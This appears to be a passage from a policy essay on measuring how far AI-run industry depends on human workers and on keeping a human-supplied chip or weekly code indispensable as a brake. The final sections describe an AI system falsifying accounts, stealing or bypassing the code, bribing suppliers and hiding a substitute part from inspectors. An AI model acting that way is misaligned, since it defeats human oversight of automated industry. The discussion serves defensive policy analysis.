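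| Share of imported parts | Manufacturers, customs agencies | Parts with no substitute, and how long stocks would last |

Official employment figures show how many people work in an industry, but not how many of them AI depends on. Suppose an electricity company has 10,000 workers and sells 5% of its power to data centres. A proportional share would be 500 workers, but if the data centres were its only customers, the company might still need 3,000 to look after the power stations and lines. Outsourcing can also make a factory's workforce look smaller than it is, because a factory that hires a repair company has fewer employees but needs just as many people.

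An average level of automation is even less useful. If machines do all the work in nine of ten supply links and none in the tenth, the average is 90%, but without workers production stops when stocks from the tenth run out. Recording how long each link could run unattended and what would stop it would be more useful. Strikes and evacuations provide some evidence, although managers often build up stocks before a strike. Companies may refuse to publish the details because competitors could learn from them.

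Robot production is easier to count. If yearly output rises from N₁ to N₂ over t years, its doubling time is:

T = t × ln 2 ÷ ln(N₂ ÷ N₁)

Growth from 10,000 to 40,000 robots in two years gives a doubling time of one year. New industries often grow this quickly from a small base, so the growth alone is weak evidence that an industrial explosion is starting. The number of robots in use also depends on how long they last. A company that makes 40,000 a year will have 200,000 in use after five years if each lasts at least that long, but only 40,000 if they wear out after a year.

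The doubling time also can't show whether people or robots did the work. A manufacturer could double its output by hiring twice as many people, which would bring it no closer to self-replication. Stronger evidence would be rapid growth in the output of robots, machinery, metals and electricity together, with little growth in the number of people employed to make them.

Cotra and Timothy B. Lee would also track the robots' abilities. Cotra suggests plotting improvements in robotic hands and asks whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle would be cost rather than knowledge, and mass production might reduce the cost. Lee would especially watch cost and ease of repair. They differ over specialised machines, which Cotra would count as progress towards self-sufficiency even if few humanoid robots were in use.

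Customs records cover only goods that cross a national border, so they would miss an automated factory's dependence on a human-run supplier in the same country. They also measure goods by weight and price, so an essential chip can look unimportant because it is light and inexpensive. Manufacturers' parts lists are more useful, if someone also asks about stocks and substitutes.

A factory's stock of chips runs out sooner if the factory is growing. A factory that uses 1,000 chips a month and has 24,000 in storage can run for two years without deliveries. If it expands and its chip use doubles every year, the same stock lasts only about 15 months. To estimate how soon an embargo would take effect, an inspector would therefore need the factory's growth plans as well as its inventory.

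An AI system running a company could falsify the accounts, so inspectors would need evidence from other sources, such as electricity use, satellite images and suppliers' sales records. These could reveal a large hidden factory more easily than a small change that removed the system's last need for people.

### Keeping a human-supplied part indispensable

A government could go further and require automated industries to keep depending on people for something. Ellery's lunar salt and the artificial "vitamins" proposed for molecular replicators are versions of this idea. On Earth, the machines might have to rely on chips from factories that people run, or on a code that people send them every week.

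A cap on imported parts would slow growth, as in the earlier factory example, but existing machines might run for years without new chips. Machines that needed a weekly code would stop within days if people withheld it. However, a capable AI system might steal the code or modify the machines to ignore it, which would be easier than copying a physical chip. Using both controls would let people stop the machines quickly and give them a slower method that is harder to evade.

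The direct cost of the requirement could be small. The chip factory in an earlier example could keep ten technicians for $1 million a year, or 0.01% of its $10 billion revenue. Slower growth would cost much more. If waiting for human-supplied parts lengthened an industry's doubling time from 12 months to 14, a competitor that started at the same size and ignored the requirement would be about 1.6 times as large after five years and 2.7 times as large after ten.

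A company or country that accepted the requirement alone would therefore face growing pressure to drop it. Amodei's proposed waiting period has the same problem. A law can solve it only for the companies the law covers, so rival countries would have to agree to the same restriction and let each other check compliance.

The other main weakness is that someone could find a substitute for the required part. If the chance of this is 10% each year, the part has only a 35% chance of still being indispensable after ten years. If three such parts were required, the chance that at least one still had no substitute would rise to 72%, assuming the discoveries were independent. They probably would not be, because an AI system good enough to replace one part would be more likely to replace the others. The requirement is better suited to gaining time than to keeping control permanently.

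It also matters who supplies the part. If only a few hundred people can make it, an AI system or a dictator could bribe or threaten them. Spreading the work among many people in several countries would be more expensive, but it would make bribery and threats harder and leave more people with some bargaining power.

Suppliers could test whether the restriction still works by withholding the part from one factory for longer than its known stocks should last. If production continued, the factory would have a hidden stock or a substitute. If production stopped, the restriction might still have failed, because an AI system that had found a substitute could shut the factory down to hide the substitute.
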